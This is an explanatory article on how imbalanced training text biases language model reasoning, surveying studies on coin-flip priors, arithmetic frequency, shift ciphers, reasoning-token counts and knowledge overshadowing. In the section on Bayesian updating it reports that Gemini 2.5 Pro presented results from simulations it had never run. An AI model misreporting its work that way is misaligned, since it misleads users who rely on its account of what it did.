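# How large language models inherit reasoning biases from imbalanced training data, and how prompts can counteract them

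## How unequal training text shapes what a model predicts

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns from a large body of writing in which some facts, phrasings, numbers and kinds of problem appear far more often than others. This imbalance can cause errors in its predictions. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told several small models how often a coin lands heads, then measured the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. Models without instruction training mostly gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent, whatever figure the prompt contained.

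The prompt contained everything needed for the right answer, so this is a reasoning bias. A reasoning bias is a systematic error in which an answer follows something other than the information and logic of the problem. The suspected source is imbalance, meaning a large difference in how often competing items occur in the training distribution. The training distribution is how often each word, fact, phrasing and problem type occurs in the text a model learned from.

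### Tokens, prediction and loss

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. In some of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, "tails" takes two tokens, apparently because the word was too rare to get its own token.

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Pretraining reduces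 the average penalty over the whole text, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a phrase in the training text continues with A 99 times in 100 and with B once. If nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the two cases, the model minimises its cross-entropy loss by giving A a probability of 99 per cent and B 1 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that training on this loss tends to leave a model calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

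Training only weakly favors learning when to expect B, even if an earlier word reveals it. Learning to use that word would cut the average loss on this phrase by at most 0.056, because the model already does well by expecting A. If A and B were equally common, it would cut the loss by up to 0.69, about twelve times as much.

The same arithmetic holds across a whole vocabulary. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) write the total loss as an average over words, weighted by how often each occurs. The 2,500 most frequent words make up about three quarters of both the text and the loss. When they enlarged the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, the overall loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136, but the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4. The model improved on the measure used in training, while the probability it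 typically gave a rare word when that word was correct fell about ninefold.

Limited capacity makes this worse. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares a model of bounded size to someone packing a knapsack. Capacity goes where adding more lowers the loss most, and fact-rich material may get none if its share of the mixture is too small. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rare facts also produce few and erratic weight updates, which later updates from common material often overwrite. *PretrainRL* (2026) considers two facts of the same type, one perhaps hundreds of times more frequent than the other, and argues that the model carries the frequent fact over to cases where the rare one is correct, producing a "low-probability truth and high-probability falsehood".

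### Later stages of training

How common something is in training data depends partly on the people who assemble the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published for its Olmo 3 models. Web pages supply 76.1 per cent of the 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 per cent. The team removed duplicates, which cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then repeated some of what it wanted more of, so 137 billion tokens of code became 409 billion in the final mixture. Frequency on the web is therefore only a rough guide to frequency in training, and frequency in the world is an even rougher one.

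A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers the question instead. Preference training then compares responses and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters make the comparisons.

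A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A prompt can ask an ordinary model for one. A reasoning model has had extra training, often with rewards for answers that a program can check, to write a long chain of thought without being asked. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the continuing dispute over whether these chains amount to reasoning in the human sense. Reasoning models have nevertheless reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one solved a famous open research problem in May 2026. The dispute matters less here than the fact that each token of the chain becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer.

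All these stages change the weights. Which of them is responsible for a given bias is something that only training experiments can settle.

### Prior against evidence

A model's prior is its tendency towards an answer before it takes account of the details in the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a simple picture of how prior and prompt combine:

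P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(answer) × P(prompt | answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the prompt. The right side is the product of the prior and the likelihood, which is how probable this prompt would be if that answer were correct. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the product for every candidate answer and rescale the results to add up to one.

With two candidate answers, one common and one rare, the prior odds might be 99 to 1 for the common one. A clue in the prompt that is 20 times as likely if the rare answer is right changes the odds to 20 to 99 for the rare answer, a probability of about 17 per cent. A clue that is 200 times as likely changes them to 200 to 99, or about 67 per cent.

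| Strength of clue for the rare answer | Odds, rare to common | Probability of the rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 20 to 1 | 20 : 99 | 17% |
| 99 to 1 | 99 : 99 | 50% |
| 200 to 1 | 200 : 99 | 67% |

Many researchers work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, because this turns multiplication into addition. The prior sets a starting point, and each independent clue moves it by a fixed amount. Two independent clues of 20 to 1 combine to give 400 to 1, which raises a rare answer from about 1 per cent to 80 per cent. Repeating a clue adds no new evidence, so if repetition improves a real model's answer, the model was giving the clue too little weight the first time.

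A prompt-level method changes the model's input, or how several calls to the model are arranged, without changing its weights. In the example, such a method can add a clue, make a buried one prominent, or have the model write out what the clue implies. The weights that produced the 99 to 1 stay the same, so they will produce it again in the next conversation unless the method is used again.

A model's prior does not always need correcting. After the 20 to 1 clue, the common answer is still right 83 per cent of the time if cases occur in the same proportions as in the training text. Chung and Kim found that the 2,500 words that dominate pretraining also cover about three quarters of the text in standard tests, which helps to explain why fitting common patterns raises scores. The prior does harm when the case is unusual, as when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres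 away.

The clues in reasoning problems are also often decisive. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. The clue has zero likelihood if the answer is Einstein, so it rules him out however strongly the prior favors him. A model that still answers "Einstein" must be treating a decisive clue as a weak one. Hu and colleagues build this into their mathematical model by assuming that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, so training frequencies decide the answer. They present this as a simplification and accept that stronger evidence in the prompt can reverse the outcome.

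Their experiment shows how much evidence in the prompt can reduce errors. They wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. When the prompt gave only the two names, error rates across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting ran from 2.5 per cent (for Gemini, which had helped to write the questions) to 37.2 per cent. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, with the models' weights unchanged, the highest rate was 3.4 per cent and six of the eight combinations made no errors.

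The experiment does not establish that frequency caused the errors. Hu and colleagues had no access to the training data, and using fame as the obvious stand-in for frequency does not support that explanation, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the pair. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from associations between particular people and particular awards, posts or fields, which is plausible, but they did not measure those associations.

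### Where real models depart from the formula

A network computes the left side of the formula directly, without storing priors and likelihoods separately, and nothing forces the result to obey Bayes' rule. An often-cited 2022 proof by Xie and colleagues derives Bayesian behaviour from next-token prediction, but only for an ideal predictor trained on a particular kind of artificial text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts.

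In the coin experiment, Gupta and colleagues found that models that barely responded to a plain statement of the coin's bias moved towards the correct figure when the prompt listed actual flips. By the formula, the statement should outweigh any number of flips. Three flips helped noticeably, but even a hundred did not bring the models all the way to the correct figure. The models also gave older flips less weight than recent ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the updating was broadly Bayesian and that most of the error came from bad priors.

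The order of examples can also change a model's probabilities, even for a series of coin flips, where only the totals carry information. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured the overall departure from Bayes. After 256 examples of a two-outcome process, a model with 7 billion weights lost only 0.02 bits per prediction compared with the exact Bayesian answer, though the task is about as simple as possible.

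On harder tasks, models fall well short of Bayesian answers, but a chain of thought closes much of the gap. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins, gave models the prior and every relevant probability in the prompt, and asked for updated probabilities after each of six experiments. Without reasoning, the models' final success rates fell at least 30 per cent short of an exact Bayesian calculation. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched that calculation. In a version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it ran a simulation and came close to the Bayesian reference, which was also approximated by simulation.

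Changing the model's weights is the other way to close the gap. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task in which a model infers a traveller's preferences from earlier choices and recommends one of three flights. Before training on this task, the model agreed with the Bayesian recommendation about a third of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Training it on a Bayesian program's recommendations raised agreement to 84 per cent, while training it on the traveller's true choices raised agreement to 69 per cent.

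### Imbalance and its neighbours

Training text can be imbalanced even when all of it is true. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examines questions that have two verified accounts and counts the documents supporting each account in a web collection, which stands in for undisclosed training data. The larger the gap between the two counts, the more often models recalled only the dominant account.

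A model can also repeat an error because its training text contains it, a problem Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". This differs from imbalance, but the two problems occur together when a misconception appears in the text more often than its correction.

There is no sharp line between missing and imbalanced data, since a fact that appears only once is nearly absent. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Missing data does not explain the errors on the scientist questions, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, got both underlying facts right when asked about them separately for 76 per cent of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist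 in 19 per cent of those.

Social prejudice concerns what text associates with groups of people. It can come from imbalance, when a stereotyped pairing appears more often than the alternatives, and it becomes a reasoning bias when a model follows the stereotype even though facts in the prompt contradict it. But prejudice can do harm even when the model makes no reasoning error, and most imbalances, like the one between heads and tails, have nothing to do with groups of people.

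Unequal frequency is also only one possible explanation for a skewed answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the cognitive biases of language models, their systematic departures from rational judgment, to three sources. The first is pretraining data, which contains human errors of judgment. The second is architecture, because most language models use causal masking, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it and so favours some positions whatever the data contain. The third is alignment, the training meant to bring a model into line with human wishes, because human raters can pass on their own biases. An order effect like the one in the coin-flip sequences could therefore arise even from perfectly balanced text. Attributing an error to imbalance requires at least showing that the error grows and shrinks with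 frequency in the training text.

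## Accuracy on common and rare numbers, answers and tasks

When a developer has published a model's training text, researchers can look for this pattern directly by counting how often a term occurs in the text and comparing that count with the model's accuracy on questions that contain the term. Arithmetic suits this test because multiplying by 23 uses the same method as multiplying by 24. A model that had fully learned the method would do equally well with both numbers, however often each appeared in training.

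### Counting numbers in the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues made this comparison in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using three models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion weights. All three were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text. The team counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often terms such as 23 and 18, or 24 and "hours", appeared within five words of each other.

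They then set the models eleven tasks. Two were plain multiplication and addition, with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. Another two replaced "times" or "plus" with the sign "#", so the model had to infer the operation from solved examples in the prompt. The other seven converted units of time, such as hours to minutes. To summarise the results, the team defined a performance gap:

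performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

For multiplication, they averaged the model's accuracy for each first number over all the second numbers, then ranked the first numbers by their frequency in the Pile. For time conversions, they ranked the numbers by how often each occurred near the unit. The table gives results for the largest model, GPT-J, with 2 and with 16 solved examples in the prompt.

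| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 88.6% | 16.4 points |
| Addition written with "#" | 7.8% | 18.1 points | 26.2% | 38.5 points |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4% | 58.0 points | 42.8% | 80.1 points |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 points | 100% | 0 points |

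GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers in these tests occurred millions of times in the Pile, its training data.

Adding solved examples to the prompt helped mainly with common numbers on several tasks. Accuracy on converting hours to minutes more than doubled between 2 and 16 examples, but the gap between common and rare numbers grew from 58 to 80 points. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero after the number. GPT-J learned to do this for every number in the test.

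The gap means little without the overall accuracy, because it is zero both for a model that answers everything correctly and for one that answers everything wrongly. Razeghi and colleagues add that a zero gap would probably not be enough to show that a model reasons.

### How the correlation changes with model size

In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on public text in a fixed order, and saved 154 copies of each during training. They repeated the arithmetic tests on these copies, counting how often each number had appeared in the text the copy had been trained on so far. Accuracy began to correlate with frequency about 45 per cent of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. On multiplication, the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers widened as training continued.

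Biderman and colleagues call the correlation an emergent property of larger models, but this does not mean that small models depend less on frequency. Models with under a billion weights rarely answered correctly even with 16 solved examples, so their accuracy was too low to vary much with frequency. In the earlier study, the smaller models succeeded mainly on the most common numbers.

Still larger models seem to do better on rarer items. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 between models' accuracy at expanding clinical abbreviations and the estimated counts of those terms in the training text. Among models of 7 to 65 billion weights, the larger ones kept reasonable accuracy on terms with relatively few examples. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a similar advantage for larger models on rare tasks inserted into the training text by the experimenters.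 The correlation between accuracy and frequency can therefore appear when a model first learns common items and weaken as it learns rarer ones.

The measured effect of frequency also depends on what is counted. When Razeghi and colleagues ranked multiplication problems by how often the first number occurred near the correct answer, the accuracy gap with two examples in the prompt rose from 77.6 to 89.9 points. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared counts with how simply a model encodes a relation, such as the one between a country and its currency. The correlation was 0.82 for counts of the two terms together, but only 0.66 and 0.59 for counts of each term alone.

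How often a term appears in a particular line of work is a poor guide to how often it appears in training text. For one set of clinical abbreviations, *Diagnosing our datasets* found a correlation of only 0.15 between counts in hospital discharge notes and counts in a training dataset.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Most leading developers do not publish their training text, so tests on their models use public text as a stand-in. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that learning to predict the next word of internet text should affect a model's accuracy even on tasks with a single correct answer. The paper distinguishes three probabilities. The probability of the task is the chance that a random sample of text illustrates it. The probability of the output is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question. The probability of the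 input is how likely the question's text is.

One of the eleven tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A person can decode a message by converting each letter to its position in the alphabet (1 to 26), subtracting the shift, and adding 26 to any result below 1. For example, the letters of "pbzr" are numbers 16, 2, 26 and 18. If the shift is 13, subtracting it gives 3, −11, 13 and 5. Adding 26 to −11 gives 15, and letters 3, 15, 13 and 5 spell "come".

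| Encoded word | Shift | Letter numbers | After decoding | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pbzr | 13 | 16, 2, 26, 18 | 3, 15, 13, 5 | come |
| pbqr | 13 | 16, 2, 17, 18 | 3, 15, 4, 5 | code |
| eqog | 2 | 5, 17, 15, 7 | 3, 15, 13, 5 | come |

Each row takes four subtractions. The word "come" is far more likely than "code" in the sentence "Well, if they don't come, so be it", but the procedure is the same for both words. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 13, and here only the shift of 13 requires adding 26.

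Only one message fits a given cipher text, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood should determine the answer, whatever the prior. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network's estimate of the likelihood is probably imperfect, which leaves some probability for similar messages. Suppose a model treats the letters "pbqr" as evidence for "code" over "come" by only 20 to 1, while "come" is 99 times as likely in that sentence. The model will then favour "come" by about five to one.

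To test this, the team used 100 sentences from a news site as the likely messages. They made less likely messages by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length, and the least likely by also shuffling the word order. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the likely messages and 13 per cent of the least likely.

The errors themselves fit the explanation. When the team changed one word to make a likely sentence odd, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 both produced the original sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned a message about collaborating with "otters" into one about "others". With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could barely decode, it had little to rely on but its prior, and it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

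### Common and rare tasks

McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the likely messages encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. It decoded 82 per cent with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but under 3 per cent with any other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text. Writers use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

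Accuracy doesn't always rise with frequency. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The team suggests that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4.

Other tasks gave similar results, though input probability had a weaker effect. The team had predicted this, reasoning that input probability matters only when a task depends on having seen that particular input before, while output probability matters whenever a model is unsure of the answer.

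| Probability that varied | Task given to GPT-4 | Accuracy, likelier case | Accuracy, less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Joining the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Calculating (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Task | Sorting words into alphabetical order, or reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words to give a likely sentence, or an unlikely one | 97% | 53% |
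| Input | Encoding a likely sentence with a shift of 13, or an unlikely one | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 was much worse at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order, which is about 150 times as common in C4. With numbers, it scored 80 and 82 per cent on the two orders, and C4 mentions descending order about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. If sorting backwards were hard in itself, GPT-4 should have had trouble with descending numbers too.

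### Reasoning models

The prompts in those tests asked for an answer without a chain of thought, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, appeared in preview in September 2024. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the shift cipher rose from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

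Rare tasks caused o1 much less trouble. On the original tests, it did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one. Since scores near 100 per cent can hide a difference, the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting it into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On the cipher, it did equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the message was likely, but better with 13 when the message was unlikely.

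OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length in "thinking tokens". On all four tasks where output probability varied, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens to join the second letters of words than the first, although it scored 99.9 and 100 per cent on the two tasks. Token counts can therefore differ even when accuracy is nearly the same. On three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, however, o1 used almost the same number of tokens for both.

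On easy messages, a later reasoning model decodes almost every shift correctly, while ordinary models still make many errors. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 18 models on single seven-letter words across all 25 shifts. When simply asked for a chain of thought, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44 per cent, GPT-4o 80 per cent and the reasoning model o3-mini 98 per cent at its highest effort. All the words came from the most likely group, so the test includes rare tasks but no rare answers.

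Chen and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by changing the prompt. They had a model write a strategy for each of three example questions, without seeing the answers, and then condense the strategies into one instruction for all later questions. This raised accuracy from 44 to 61 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B and from 80 to 85 per cent for GPT-4o, with larger gains on the less common shifts. They suggest that the instruction helped by stating what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet, the "add 26" step in the example above.

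The remedy did not help every model. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 77 to 67 per cent. An alternative prompt, which asks the model to choose a strategy separately for each question, lowered o3-mini's accuracy at its highest effort setting to 25 per cent, largely because the model gave answers in the wrong format.

### Length of reasoning as a measure of bias

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Lee and Lai used token counts to look for stereotypes. They adapted psychology's implicit association test, which measures how much longer people take to sort words when the required pairing goes against a common association.

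In one version, the prompt lists men's names, women's names, career words and family words. It then tells the model to pair men with career and women with family, or the reverse, and asks for the category of one name, such as Steve. Either rule determines the answer, and the steps are the same. Lee and Lai ran ten tests of this kind on five models, with 20 wordings of each prompt.

On average, o3-mini used 53 per cent more reasoning tokens when the rule contradicted the association. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten tests, where it ranged from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences in eight tests. All five models used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the effect extends beyond associations about people.

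Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on all six tests of race and gender, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It often recognised the test by name in its reasoning, and it refused 21 per cent of all requests, mostly ones that asked for stereotyped pairings. o3-mini mostly refused requests for pairings that went against the stereotype, which made up 85 per cent of its refusals. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis. They think safety training probably explains Claude's pattern. If so, later training can reverse an effect expected from pretraining.

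They did not count the pairings in any training text, so the link to imbalance is an inference. Length is also an uncertain measure of effort. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that several reasoning models tend to write shorter chains when they are right. Quanta Magazine describes a study in which removing half of a chain barely affected performance.

A longer chain of reasoning also does not imply a more biased answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on reduced the bias in models' answers by up to 91 per cent in some settings. The extra tokens that Lee and Lai measured could therefore come from a model overriding an association to follow the rule.

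### Whether rarity or difficulty causes the errors

Rare items may be harder for reasons unrelated to their rarity. Small and round numbers such as 1, 2 and 10 are common in most text and are also the easiest to multiply by, which could explain part of the 77.6-point gap in multiplication. The comparison between 24 and 23 largely avoids this problem, but it is only one pair. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and accepted that other factors might contribute.

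Tokenization may also explain the correlation between a number's frequency and a model's accuracy, since a rare number may be split into several tokens. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse, who found that a leading model's accuracy in arithmetic depended on which tokens made up the numbers. The correlation could therefore arise even if the training data contained enough examples of every number.

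McCoy and colleagues controlled for several of these factors. Their improbable replacement words had as many letters and tokens as the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both spelled more than 99 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly, so the cipher results are not due to the models not knowing which letters a token contains. For the task of counting items in a list, the researchers chose common totals that were at least twice as frequent as the two numbers on either side, and used those neighbours as the rare totals. This kept the average size of common and rare totals equal. Both models were still much more accurate on the common totals. In one example, GPT-4 gave 30 for a list of 29 letters.

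These controls make it unlikely that tokens or size fully explain the results, but they do not isolate the effect of pretraining frequency. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both been instruction-tuned, and the team left that out of its analysis. A model trained to be helpful might change "otters" to "others" because the word looks like a typo.

Rare words also differ from common ones in ways other than frequency. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, with common and with rare words. Average accuracy across seven models fell from 80 per cent with common words to 66 per cent with the rarest on one kind of passive sentence, but stayed at 74 per cent on sentences that test which verbs can take an object. If rarity alone caused the errors, accuracy should have fallen on both. *FreqBLiMP* attributes the uneven results to an interaction between a word's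 rarity, the constructions it allows and how familiar the surrounding phrase is.

The same dispute continues over much stronger models. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested leading models on programming problems in obscure languages, and they scored between 0 and 11.2 per cent. It attributes the low scores to scarce training data, on the grounds that comparable models solve olympiad mathematics and do well in moderately rare languages such as Rust. But some of the languages tested are deliberately awkward to use. Programs in Whitespace, for example, consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of scarce data less well than one between two shifts of the same cipher.

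Matching items for difficulty can remove only the differences that researchers think to match. Razeghi and colleagues recommended intervening in training so that the same item can be common for one model and rare for another.

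## Training experiments that test whether imbalance is the cause

A finished model has been trained on only one set of frequencies, so researchers cannot tell from GPT-J's answers how well it would multiply by 23 if 23 had been more common than 24 in its training data. Even when frequencies in the pretraining text appear to explain a skewed answer, instruction tuning or preference training may have produced it.

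Experiments can separate these causes by changing one part of training. Researchers have tested imbalance directly by varying how often a statement appears. They have also swapped the data used after pretraining, which can only show which stage of training a behaviour depends on, and made a model forget selected documents, which can only show which text it depends on.

### Training on a chosen imbalance

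In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on statements in which "A with B gives C" appears far more often than "A with D gives E". They then asked the models about A with D. If a model answers C instead of E, the common association has displaced the rarer one, an error they call knowledge overshadowing.

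Much the same team published a follow-up a year later. There, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". A is "Happy", B is "New" and C is "Year", while D is "Groundhog" and E is "Day". A model that has seen the New Year greeting a hundred times for each Groundhog greeting may write "Happy Groundhog Year", although nothing in its training text was wrong. The team measures the effect with three quantities:

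recall rate = how often the model answers C when given A with B

hallucination rate = how often the model answers C when given A with D

relative hallucination rate = hallucination rate ÷ recall rate

Suppose a model writes "Year" after "Happy New" in 90 per cent of trials (its recall rate) and after "Happy Groundhog" in 45 per cent. Its relative hallucination rate is 45 divided by 90, or 50 per cent. A rate of 100 per cent would mean that the model wrote "Year" equally often after both phrases. Dividing by the recall rate adjusts for models that have not properly learned the common answer and so have less chance to misuse it.

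In the 2024 experiments, the team fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on a small dataset of invented events, so that the models could not draw on facts from pretraining. One question was when a fictional psychologist did his research, and the answer was a randomly chosen future year. The table gives the hallucination rates for Llama 2 7B.

| What the question turned on | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
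|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Place of an event | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Gender of a person | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| The word "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Random strings of tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The random strings are the most informative case because they have no meaning. Common strings are therefore not inherently easier than rare ones, and the two differ systematically only in how often the model saw them. This rules out the objection that rare items are inherently harder, which the studies of arithmetic and ciphers could not fully do.

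However, most of these tasks test memory, because the model can't work out an invented event's date from the question alone. The 2025 experiments added a task in which the prompt contains everything the model needs. In the common version, event A came before B and B came before C, so A was the earliest. The rare version replaced "before" with "after", which makes C the earliest. A model that still answers A shows a reasoning bias, because it has ignored the word that determines the answer.

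### How the error grows

The 2025 experiments covered ratios of common to rare examples from 2:1 to 100:1 and models from 160 million to 13 billion weights. In the language tasks, each set of training examples contained one rare example and 2 to 100 common ones. Because the number of rare examples stayed the same as the ratio rose, the increase in errors must come from competition with the common ones.

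Zhang and colleagues summarise the results on random strings in three equations, where R is the relative hallucination rate:

R(P) = α log(P / P<sub>c</sub>)

R(L) = β log(L / L<sub>c</sub>)

R(S) = γ log(S / S<sub>c</sub>)

P is the popularity ratio, the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. L is the length of the whole input divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. S is the number of weights in the model. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data, and each equation holds when the other two variables are fixed.

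Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the ratio should add the same number of percentage points, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 should add as many as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The 2024 figures follow this only roughly. On questions about time, Llama 2's rate rose by 8 points between 25:1 and 50:1 and by 12 points between 50:1 and 100:1. The line must also flatten eventually, since a model cannot give the wrong answer more than 100 per cent of the time.

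The team illustrates length with the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", to which a model replied "Kim Jong Un". The team counts seven tokens in the prompt, and only "singer" rules out the politician, so L is 7. In another example, GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive when the question was short, but a 50 per cent chance when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead".

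The effect of model size is the least certain part of the law. It conflicts with the evidence that larger models do better on rare abbreviations and rare tasks. In the 2024 tests on random strings, the average hallucination rate was 77 per cent for the smallest Pythia model and 82 per cent for one about 17 times larger, but at an imbalance of 100:1 the smallest model did worse. The hallucination rate may also make weak models look better than they are, because it counts only errors that produce the common answer, and a small model that answers at random makes many other errors.

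After fitting the law to random strings, the team used it to predict hallucination rates for models fine-tuned on the language tasks. The average error was 8 per cent of the actual rate, which would typically be about 4 points for an actual rate of 50 per cent. This agreement suggests that the errors on random strings are related to those on sentences.

It is less clear how far the law applies to ordinary pretraining. The paper describes the models in the random-string experiment as pretrained from scratch, but its appendix says Llama 2 was fine-tuned on the same data. The datasets are also tiny. In a real corpus, a word such as "singer" appears in many other sentences, which give a model far more chances to learn that it matters.

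Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to over-generalisation, in which the model applies the common pattern to cases where it does not belong. They found that stronger weight decay, a training setting that usually helps a model generalise, raised the hallucination rate, which supports their explanation. If they are right, these errors are a side effect of the generalisation that developers want.

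### A real corpus, and a remedy outside the prompt

The same team looked for overshadowing in OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both men. The team counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in Dolma and none of female ones. It also counted 112,177 mentions of female nurses and 5,124 of male nurses, and OLMo's list of male nurses included a woman and several footballers.

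These examples are weaker evidence than the training experiments. The published table contains only five prompts, all of them failures, so it cannot show whether errors become more common as the ratio grows. The counts are also crude, since the team counted no mentions of women in AI, yet OLMo's list of female AI scientists correctly included Fei-Fei Li.

To reduce overshadowing, the team changed how the model chooses its next token. Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, runs the model on the full prompt and again with the neglected word hidden. In its simplest form, it then scores each candidate token by subtraction:

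score = log P(token | full prompt) − log P(token | prompt with the word hidden)

The method removes the advantage of tokens that the model would have produced anyway. On questions about time, it raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B's chat version from 41 to 65 per cent, while asking for a chain of thought resulted in 40 per cent. The method requires the model's token probabilities and control over how the software selects from them, so it is not a prompt.

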